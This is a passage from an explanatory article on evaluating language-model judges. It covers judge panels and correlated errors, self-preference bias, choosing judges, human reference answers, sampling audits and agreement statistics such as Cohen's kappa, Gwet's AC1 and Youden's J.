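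Kohli repeated the test on two other language inference datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. The last column below shows the panel's simulated accuracy if its members had made their mistakes independently.

| Task | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Panel, if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
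| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. On MNLI, judges from the same family made only slightly more correlated mistakes than other pairs did, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93.

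The comparison with the best single judge slightly understates the panel's benefit, because an evaluator needs human labels to identify the best judge and without them might pick any of the nine. The nine judges averaged 67.5 percent accuracy on MNLI, so the panel beat the average judge by more than 4 points. A panel therefore offers some protection against choosing a poor judge.

The human majority is also a debatable standard for ambiguous sentences, where a judge may share the minority's reading. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. A more serious limitation is that picking one of a few fixed labels is unlike marking a long answer, and Kohli acknowledges that the correlation may differ for long answers.

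Asking the same judge several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote and 48.2 percent with the majority of five. Repeated votes remove some randomness, but a judge that misinterprets an answer will usually do so again.

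### Why a panel can still reduce favouritism

In the language inference tasks, no judge marked its own work or a competitor's, so those results concern accuracy, not favouritism. Pombal and colleagues tested directly for favouritism in a panel of five large models, each from a different family. The panel voted on whether each program in LiveCodeBench would pass each test. The table shows their self-preference ratio, where 1 means no favouritism. In the right-hand column, the panel replaces the single judge.

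| Answering model | Ratio when it marked itself | Ratio when the panel marked it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel clearly reduced the ratio for every model except Qwen. Most ratios also fell on IFEval, which has simpler instructions, but no change there was statistically significant.

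GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 could be due to subtle faults in its programs rather than self-preference. Four of the five votes came from other developers' models, which may have missed the same faults. Gemma's ratio is probably only 0.41 because its faults were easy to see.

These results are compatible with Kohli's. Suppose model A gives 100 wrong answers and is also one of five judges on a panel. All five judges miss the mistakes in 10 of those answers, and only A misses the mistakes in another 20. If A graded alone, it would pass 30 of its wrong answers. The panel outvotes A on the 20 and passes only the other 10, which removes two thirds of the undeserved passes.

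The effect of those 10 on the ranking depends on the other models. They give A no advantage if the judges also miss 10 percent of everyone else's wrong answers. If the judges all miss a larger share of A's mistakes than of its competitors', the panel favours A even if A has no vote. Pombal and colleagues found signs that judges tend to miss the same mistakes. On tests that every model's program had failed, where any pass is a mistake, the five judges agreed more often than expected by chance. A related judge's vote can also decide the outcome when the other four split evenly.

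It is less clear what makes a good panel. Pombal and colleagues say that a panel's success depends mainly on including accurate judges, and to a lesser extent on mixing families. But the regression they cite predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the panel's own ratio. In that regression, more accurate members are associated with higher ratios, probably because GPT-5 was both the most accurate judge and the most biased. Until someone tests this directly, mixing families is a reasonable precaution supported by modest evidence.

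### Choosing the judge

The most accurate judge available is often one of the models under test. A benchmark that tests only a few products can usually find a strong judge from another developer, but one that ranks models from every major developer has no comparably strong outside judge. Its organisers have three main ways to prevent a model from grading others from the same developer, and each has a drawback.

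| Arrangement | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Reserve one family for judging and don't rank it | Leaves a developer out, or requires a weaker judge |
| Use a panel and drop each judge's vote on its own family | Several times the marking, and models face slightly different panels |
| Give each model a single judge from another family | Scores depend on how strict each judge is |

Reserving one model as the judge is the simplest option, because every model faces the same standard and nobody has to combine votes. If the organisers reserve a smaller developer's model so that they can still rank all the major developers' models, the judge will probably be weaker than the best models it marks. It may then reject correct answers that it can't follow, which hurts the strongest models most. Also, no judge is best at everything. In *PRIMEAPE*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge for 12 combinations of language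 and criterion, and eight other judges shared the rest.

Dietz and colleagues prefer the panel that drops votes from judges related to the model being graded. It lets a benchmark rank every model and still use the strongest judges. It can be expensive, because judging costs a lot even with one model. In a file-conversion test in *Beyond Leaderboards*, the judges' 1,802 calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files. Dropping a vote from a panel of three also leaves two, which can tie.

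*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, uses three judges from rival developers and keeps all their votes. Models rated their own answers 3.23 percent higher on average. If the whole difference were favouritism, averaging the three judges would reduce it to about 1 percent, but each developer on the panel would still have roughly that advantage over any developer without a judge.

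Giving each model a different judge requires only one mark per answer, but differences between the models' marks can then reflect the strictness of the judges as well as the quality of the answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which tests agents that describe how parts of a neural network work, includes marks that show this. Two judges gave marks from 0 to 1 to descriptions by agents built on different models.

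| | GPT-5.4's descriptions | Gemini's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 as judge | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Both judges scored Gemini's descriptions higher than GPT-5.4's, by 0.12 and 0.09. If each model had received only its rival's mark, GPT-5.4 would have scored 0.58 and Gemini 0.60, and most of the difference would have disappeared. Subtracting a fixed amount for leniency wouldn't fully correct this, because Gemini scored Claude's descriptions 0.09 higher than GPT-5.4 did but Qwen's slightly lower. A panel that drops each judge's votes on its own developer's models has a milder version of the same problem, since a developer with a lenient judge loses that judge's marks.

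The researchers instead had both judges mark everything and took the lower mark for each description. This stops either judge from inflating a score alone, but either can still lower a rival's score, and the stricter judge largely determines the result.

Many organisers keep one judge that is related to some of the models and check whether another judge would change the ranking. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's later collection of factual tests, does this for its short questions answered from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks each reply three times against a reference answer. It is also one of the models tested, and it placed second behind its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 produced the same ranking, so Google kept the single judge, which is easier to maintain.

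That seems defensible for short facts with reference answers, which leave a judge little discretion. The check would have been stronger without Gemini on the panel. Gemini also helped build the benchmark as well as judge answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the original answers using web search, and the organisers discarded questions if it couldn't find support for them in Wikipedia. Three people then checked each remaining answer, which guards against wrong answers but not against a selection of questions that happens to suit Gemini.

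*User as Code* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI assistants, also used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and then had Claude Opus 4.7 mark every answer again. On both benchmarks, the two judges ranked the seven systems in the same order. This was a fairly easy test to pass, because all seven systems used Gemini 3 Flash to write their answers, so any bias towards Gemini would have helped them all.

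*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) counts invented claims in answers based on documents. As a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked a competitor, o3-mini-high, narrowly above itself, while o3-mini-high and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini first. The organisers keep a single judge to save money, and note that it sometimes outperforms the majority vote of three judges.

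For short answers with a dependable reference, one accurate judge and a second marking of every answer by a rival developer's model are probably enough. For open-ended answers, a panel that excludes votes from related models is safer, especially if the organisers publish each judge's marks so that readers can see where the rankings differ. Agreement between judges is limited evidence that a ranking is right, because two models can produce the same ranking by making the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend estimating a judge's errors separately for each answering model, using answers whose correct marks are already known.

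## What do the human graders contribute?

When no program can check an answer, people have to supply the correct marks. They write or check the reference answers that the judge uses, which makes its marks more accurate. They also mark a sample of the models' answers so that evaluators can measure the judge's accuracy.

### Writing and checking reference answers

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a human-written reference helps a judge. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 business and finance questions with answers, such as how to account for a two-year lease on telephones. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and verify. The researchers corrected the references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, added those questions to the set, and had six models answer all 200.

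Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure". They had the reference and could look things up, but could not ask a chatbot. They had to mark an answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong. The researchers then dropped the 14 percent of answers on which the graders reached no consensus or mostly chose "not sure".

Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judge worked with no reference answer, with one it had written itself, and with the human one. In one task, the judge saw one right and one wrong answer and had to pick the right one. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the human graders on questions it had answered wrongly itself. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

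| Judge | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the three figures were 0.78, 0.86 and 0.92. A human reference therefore helps a little on questions the judge answers correctly and much more on those it gets wrong. The judge's own reference doesn't help on a question it got wrong, because the judge then compares every answer with an incorrect one.

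Having a human reference can matter more than the choice of judge. When the judges marked single answers, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without any.

Some of this improvement may come from the study's design. The graders were told to mark only against the reference and to treat it as correct even if they suspected an error, so a judge with the same reference would agree with them even where the reference was wrong. A further test suggests this is not the main reason. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers used its answers as references, since people had already verified them. With these references, kappa across the five judges was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human-written references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones.

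Having people check a model's draft reference may therefore be nearly as good as having them write one from scratch. The draft should preferably come from a model that is neither the judge nor under test, because judges in the study passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. This gap was especially large when judges used their own references or none, and human references narrowed it.

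These judges date from 2024, and current models would answer more of the questions correctly. But a benchmark hard enough to separate the leading models will probably still contain questions its judge gets wrong.

Even a correct reference can't list every acceptable answer. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,191 riddles in 51 languages. A native speaker wrote each riddle and its reference answer, and another checked them. Native speakers then marked many of the models' answers and labelled some as valid alternatives to the reference. The benchmark's two model judges each rejected 25 to 29 percent of these alternatives, but only about 5 percent of the answers that people had labelled as correct. The researchers could find this weakness only because people had also marked the answers.

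### Marking a sample of answers

A sound check of the judge has six steps.

1. The graders see neither the answering model's name nor the judge's verdict. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance, and a famous name could sway a grader in the same way.
2. The graders get the judge's instructions and the same material. If only the judge has a reference answer, a difference in marks may come from the reference rather than from the judge's ability.
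3. Two people mark each answer separately. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by AI models, three pairs of graders each marked 30 replies, so that all 90 had two human marks as well as the judge's.
4. The evaluators record how often the two people agree before they discuss anything. This figure shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. In *EUDAIMONIA*, people agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the judge.
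5. The two graders then settle their differences, or a third person decides. The evaluators keep the original marks as well.
6. The sample includes answers by every model under test, and both answers that the judge passed and answers that it failed.

A human-graded sample that covers all the models can show whether the judge agrees with humans more closely on some models than on others. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge's scores were closer to the human consensus for work produced with Claude models than for work produced with GPT models. In BLUEX v2, the reviewers marked replies by only five of the 21 models, so nobody checked the judge's grades for the other 16.

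If a judge passes 900 of 1,000 answers, a random sample of 100 will contain only about 10 fails, too few to estimate how often the judge fails correct answers. The evaluators could instead draw 50 passes and 50 fails, but they would then have to weight the results. Suppose the human graders find that 45 of the 50 passes and 10 of the 50 fails are correct. Without weighting, the model's accuracy would be 55 percent. But passes make up 90 percent of all the model's answers, so the proper estimate is 0.9 × 90 percent + 0.1 × 20 percent, or 83 percent.

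Grading the same number of answers from each group helps in studying rare verdicts, but it makes the estimate of a model's overall score less precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated such audits using GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. They grouped the responses by how confident GPT-5.5 said it was, then revealed whether 200 of them were correct. The estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they drew equally from each group, and by 2.5 when they drew in proportion to group size. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8.

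### Reviewing only the disagreements

One way to save work is to have two model judges mark every answer and show people only the answers on which the judges disagree. These tend to be hard to grade. In *CulturalRiddles*, two native speakers disagreed about the correctness of 27 percent of these answers, about eight times the rate for the rest.

People who review only the answers the judges disagree on never see the mistakes that both judges make. Nguyen and colleagues found that their two judges shared about two thirds of their errors and were most lenient toward the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0 percent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9 percent of the GPT-5.5 answers that people had rejected. One judge was a Gemini model, but the other came from DeepSeek, so bias toward a judge's own model family can't alone explain this leniency.

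Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli tested nine judges on language inference, and they voted unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, but about 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Reviewers who checked only the items where the judges disagreed would have had to check 681 items and would still have missed these errors.

Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, and use a further test only on patients whose two results differ. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that discrepancy analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. The further test can show that the new test was right when the two disagreed, but it can't detect cases where both gave the same wrong result. Evaluators can avoid this bias by also marking a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree, and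 weighting the two groups as above.

### Seeing the model's verdict first

Graders stop being an independent check if they see a model's verdict before reaching their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 paid online workers. In the main part of the experiment, five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Some groups also saw GPT-4's suggested themes.

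Without GPT-4's suggestions, the majority of workers chose 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With them, the majority chose between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the page presented the suggestions. The researchers scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same each time.

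This problem did not show up in the workers' agreement with one another. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose rose from 8 percent to as much as 38 percent, which would normally suggest that the labels were reliable. The workers also took longer with the suggestions, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

Expert graders with a reference answer may be harder to sway than online workers on a subjective task. Some model suggestions are also worth accepting. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of inferring facts about speakers from text, a model correctly took "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the human annotators had missed.

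*WhoSaidIt* kept this benefit by showing annotators the model's output only after they had recorded their own judgements. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. A benchmark can do the same to improve its reference answers, but it should compare the judge with the graders' first marks, or with marks that people settled without seeing the judge's verdict. If people revise marks only where the judge disagreed, the revisions can only increase agreement with the judge.

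### When human marks are wrong

Independent graders also make mistakes. Choi and colleagues work out the effect of these mistakes from the shares of right and wrong answers that graders pass. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its graders pass 95 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Graders pass | Graders fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 76 | 4 |
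| 20 wrong answers | 2 | 18 |

The graders pass 78 answers when 80 are right, so the model seems slightly worse than it is. Their mistakes distort the judge's measured error rate more. A perfect judge would pass all the right answers, including the 4 that the graders failed. An evaluator who trusts the graders would conclude that the judge had wrongly passed 4 of 22 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 18 percent, when the true rate is zero.

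Marking more answers at the same error rates doesn't remove this bias. Evaluators can correct for it if they know how often their graders err, which they can measure on a smaller set of answers that experts have marked carefully. Without those error rates, one mark per answer isn't enough, because many combinations of model accuracy and human error could produce a pass rate of 78 percent. Choi and colleagues recommend marking answers more than once or having experts decide. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not test it with real graders.

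Human errors can also make a judge look better than it is. In the example, the judge made no mistakes, so every human error counted against it. But if the grader and the judge both accept a confident, well-written wrong answer, their shared mistake counts as agreement. Choi and colleagues' correction for the judge's error rates assumes that, for any given answer, the judge is no more likely to make a mistake when the grader does. That assumption is hard to defend if the grader has seen the judge's verdict.

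### When there is no single right mark

Two graders can disagree without either being wrong, especially about quality. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three benchmarks in which several people scored software texts. One has 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write about changes to their code. Six people scored each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described the change and how well it gave the reason. All six gave the same score for only 8.5 percent of the descriptions and 21 percent of the reasons. For nearly half the messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

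Researchers often treat the median of human graders' scores as the truth, then compare the judge's agreement with that median to the agreement among individual graders. He and colleagues point out that this favours the judge, because a median is steadier than any one grader's scores. They instead left out one grader at a time and compared that grader with the median of the others. By this standard, the best judge from each of the three original studies did worse than a human grader overall.

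Choosing items because people disagree about them guarantees low agreement among those people, which can make a model judge look better by comparison. Some judges still seemed to do better than people on disputed items alone. But when He and colleagues replaced the judge with a person who had played no part in the selection, that person showed the same apparent advantage on the content of disputed code summaries.

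A grader may also find two marks reasonable but have to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that people and model judges may choose differently in such cases, which distorts their measured agreement. The researchers tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The usual method, which compares judges with a single human label, selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable marks. One remedy is to let graders select every mark they consider reasonable.

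Most disagreements between graders over short factual answers are probably mistakes that a third person can settle. For judgements of quality, keeping every grader's mark is better than forcing a single one. Leaving out disputed answers, as Krumdick and colleagues did, makes the comparison cleaner but probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because in a real benchmark the judge has to mark those answers too.

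## How are percent agreement and Cohen's kappa calculated, and what do they miss?

After a model judge and a human grader have marked the same answers, evaluators usually summarize their agreement as one number. *Percent agreement* is the share of answers to which both gave the same mark. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares that share with the agreement the two would reach if they marked independently.

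### Both measures on 200 answers

Suppose a judge and a person each pass or fail the same 200 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Person fails | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

They agree on the 110 answers that both passed and the 60 that both failed:

percent agreement = (110 + 60) ÷ 200 = 85%

Some of these matches would occur even if the judge never read the answers. The person passes 60 percent of the answers and the judge passes 65 percent. If they kept these pass rates but marked independently, they would both pass 0.60 × 0.65 = 39 percent of the answers and both fail 0.40 × 0.35 = 14 percent. *Chance agreement* is the sum of the two, 53 percent. Kappa is the agreement above chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

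kappa = (percent agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.85 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) = 0.32 ÷ 0.47 = 0.68

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse.

*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of lecture notes on medical statistics, gives an example of why correcting for chance matters. Pairs of observers on a panel agreed on 60 to 82.5 percent of their decisions about what was "appropriate". If each observer had chosen "appropriate" 80 percent of the time, chance agreement would have been 68 percent, and the pairs near the bottom of the range would have agreed less often than expected by chance, which percent agreement alone doesn't show.

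### When most answers pass

Now suppose the answering models do better, and the person passes 180 of the 200 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Person fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Percent agreement is still 85 percent, but both graders now pass 90 percent of the answers. Chance agreement is therefore 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82 percent, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.17. From here on, "mixed set" means the answers with the 60 percent human pass rate, and "skewed set" means those with the 90 percent rate.

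In the skewed set, the person failed 20 answers, and the model judge caught 5 of them. A judge that failed a random tenth of all answers would catch about 2, and a perfect judge would catch all 20. This judge therefore caught 3 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 18, which gives the kappa of 0.17.

*AdversaBench* (2026), which looks for prompts that make models fail, notes that Feinstein and Cicchetti named this pattern the paradox of high agreement and low kappa in 1990. In the extreme case, kappa is exactly zero. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people report on social media, on samples where one of the two annotators gave every item the most common mark. When one grader never varies their marks, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero however often the other grader agrees.

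### A flaw in kappa or a fair warning?

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) treats such results as a fault in the measure. In one of the paper's examples, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 and disagree about the other 7. They agree 94.4 percent of the time, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests.

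Gwet also showed that kappa can change while the graders' skill stays the same. Suppose two graders make their mistakes independently, and each grader is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Let a and b be their accuracies and r the share of answers that are truly right. Then:

kappa = k ÷ (k + (1 − percent agreement) ÷ 2), where k = (2a − 1)(2b − 1) × r(1 − r)

The term r(1 − r) is largest when half the answers are right, and shrinks towards zero as the answers become nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If both graders are 90 percent accurate, they agree on 82 percent of the answers regardless of what share is right, but kappa varies greatly with that share.

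| Share of answers that are right | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.39 |
| 95% | 82% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.07 |

The opposing view is that a low kappa accurately reflects how little the marks show. In Gwet's example, the raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait, so there is no evidence that they can recognise such a person. A benchmark needs a judge that can recognise wrong answers, and the judge in the skewed set missed 15 of the 20 wrong answers.

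Both sides are partly right about the two sets of 200 answers, because both the mix of right and wrong answers and the judge's ability to catch wrong ones changed. In each set, the judge passed 92 percent of the answers that the person passed. But of the answers that the person failed, the judge failed 75 percent in the mixed set and only 25 percent in the skewed set. If that rate had stayed at 75 percent, the judge would have caught 15 of the 20 wrong answers in the skewed set, and agreement would have been 90 percent, chance agreement 78 percent and kappa 0.55. So the change in the mix explains only about a quarter of the fall in kappa from 0.68 to 0.17, and the judge's failure to catch wrong answers explains the rest.

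A low kappa on one benchmark is a good reason to check how the judge handles the rarer mark. Comparing kappas between benchmarks is riskier, since a judge with the same error rates on both can score 0.68 on one and 0.55 on the other. Kappa also tends to rise when evaluators add extra failed answers to the human-marked sample on a benchmark where most answers pass, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

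### Measures that change less with the mix

Prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, replaces chance agreement with a fixed 50 percent when there are two possible marks. The formula then becomes 2 × percent agreement − 1, which gives 0.70 for both sets of answers. PABAK is therefore percent agreement on a different scale.

Gwet's alternative, called AC1, starts from an account of how graders work. They mark some answers with certainty and correctly, and guess on the others as if tossing a coin. Only the guesses can produce agreement by chance. If nearly all the answers get the same mark, Gwet takes this as a sign that the graders seldom guessed, since coin tosses would have produced a more even split. With p as the average of the two graders' pass rates:

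AC1's chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

In the skewed set, p is 0.90 and chance agreement is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.82. In the mixed set, AC1 is 0.72. The table also includes a judge that passes every answer in the skewed set without reading it.

| | Mixed set | Skewed set | Skewed set, judge passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0 |
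| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Share of human-failed answers that the judge also failed | 75% | 25% | 0% |

AC1 rises from left to right as the judge gets worse at catching wrong answers. This isn't a flaw in AC1 if graders guess by tossing a coin. For the two graders who are each 90 percent accurate, Gwet's account implies that they guess on a fifth of the answers and that their true reliability is 0.78. AC1 approaches this value as the mix of right and wrong answers becomes extreme, while kappa approaches zero. But a judge that can't follow an answer may well pass it because it is fluent and confident, and this leniency then raises AC1 as if it were skill.

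Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the two measures compare agreement with completely different baselines. AC1 uses 2 × p × (1 − p), the rate at which two independent graders with pass rate p would disagree, whereas kappa uses the rate at which they would agree. In the skewed set, these rates are 18 and 82 percent. A judge whose marks are unrelated to the person's is expected to get a kappa of zero but can get a high AC1.

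*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's objection, along with simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. A steadier figure is useful only if it measures what the evaluator wants to know. Scott's pi averages the two graders' pass rates before calculating chance agreement but, like kappa, it is 0.68 for the mixed set and 0.17 for the skewed one. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used pi instead of kappa in *Judging the Judges* because of theoretical objections to kappa.

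Some researchers now omit Cohen's kappa. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied whether citations sway model judges, and had two people check the pairs of answers used in the test. The two people agreed on 92 percent of 200 pairs, most of which were meant to contain equivalent answers. The paper reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.92, and explains that it omits Cohen's kappa because that measure drops sharply when most items get the same mark.

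Kappa would have been low there. Both people chose "equivalent" for 183 pairs and agreed on a different mark for only one. If one of them chose "equivalent" in each of the 16 disagreements, kappa would have been between about 0.07 and 0.11. The marks are good evidence that most of the pairs are equivalent, as the researchers intended, but almost no evidence that the two people can agree on which pairs aren't.

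The same explanation doesn't work for the 100 pairs behind the paper's main claim, in which one answer had better supporting evidence. The two people agreed on all 100, choosing the better-supported answer in 91 and giving some other mark in 9. When two people agree on every item and use more than one mark, kappa is 1 however skewed the marks are.

Publishing the four counts avoids most of this dispute, because readers can then calculate any measure they prefer. *Move Fast and Mend Things* instead reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1 together.

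### Choosing between judges

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that agreement is the wrong thing to measure when evaluators trust the human marks and want to pick a judge. A benchmark compares how often models pass, so a good judge is one that preserves the differences between them. The pass rate that a judge reports depends on its false-positive rate and its *sensitivity*, the share of truly correct answers that it passes:

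reported pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true pass rate)

Youden's J is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. Multiplying a change in the true pass rate by J gives the change in the reported pass rate. Taking the person's marks as the truth, J is 0.67 in the mixed set and 0.17 in the skewed set, so a true 10-point difference between two models would appear as about 7 points in the mixed set and less than 2 in the skewed set. Unlike kappa, J would have stayed at 0.67 if only the mix of correct and incorrect answers had changed.

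J and kappa can favour different judges. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of these but wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B's marks were correct more often, 90 percent of the time against 85 percent, and kappa calculated from these counts is also higher for B, at 0.42 against 0.38. But A has the higher J. If two models truly differed by 10 points in how often they broke the rule, A's marks would show a difference of about 6 points and B's about 5.

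This reasoning assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every answering model, which isn't true of a judge that is biased towards some models. It also requires reliable human marks. Kappa treats the two graders alike, so it doesn't need reliable marks from either and is better suited to comparing two people when neither is known to be right.

### More graders and longer scales

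Ordinary kappa is for two graders and treats every disagreement as equally serious. On a scale from 0 to 3, a 2 against a 3 counts the same as a 0 against a 3. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) added a version that can give partial credit for smaller disagreements. This version suits two graders who use ordered scores, but the evaluator has to decide how much each size of disagreement should count, and should publish that choice.

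When three or more graders mark each answer, Fleiss' kappa is the usual choice. It extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, and does not require the same people to mark every answer. Gwet warns in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the usual formula for the variance of Fleiss' kappa, which common software uses, is not valid for calculating a confidence interval.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the three. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, a comparison of 21 model judges, note that it handles more than two graders as well as ordered and numeric scales. It also allows for missing marks, so it is practical when each person has marked only part of the sample. However, its value still depends on the mix of marks.

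### What counts as a good kappa?

Papers often translate kappa into words using the bands that Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed.

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch labeled ranges of kappa to discuss one example, in which a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the same patients' records. Their counts of the diagnoses give kappas of about 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients. Landis and Koch called the divisions between ranges "clearly arbitrary" and useful only as benchmarks for discussing that example.

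Later papers sometimes use Landis and Koch's cutoffs with different labels. *AdversaBench* calls a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 "moderate", while Landis and Koch call it "substantial". Vach and Gerke point out that the bands don't carry over to AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Applying the bands to both statistics in the skewed set would label agreement on the same 200 answers "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

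The label also doesn't show whether a judge is accurate enough for a particular benchmark. Agreement in the mixed set counts as "substantial", yet the judge passed a quarter of the answers that the person failed. That error rate may be tolerable for telling a strong model from a weak one, but not for ranking two models a point apart.

### How precise is kappa?

Kappa calculated from a sample of marked answers is only an estimate. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published an approximate formula for its standard error in 1969. The table gives 95 percent ranges based on this formula for the two sets of answers, and for samples of 50 with the same proportions.

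| | Percent agreement, either set | Kappa, mixed set | Kappa, skewed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 85% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Range with 200 answers | 80% to 90% | 0.58 to 0.79 | −0.02 to 0.36 |
| Range with 50 answers | 75% to 95% | 0.47 to 0.89 | −0.21 to 0.55 |

Fifty answers from the mixed set are compatible with anything from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement, and 50 from the skewed set with anything from less agreement than chance to "moderate" agreement. The skewed set's range is so wide because the person would have failed only about 5 of the 50 answers, so one more failure caught or missed changes the result considerably. The approximation is also rough with so few failures.

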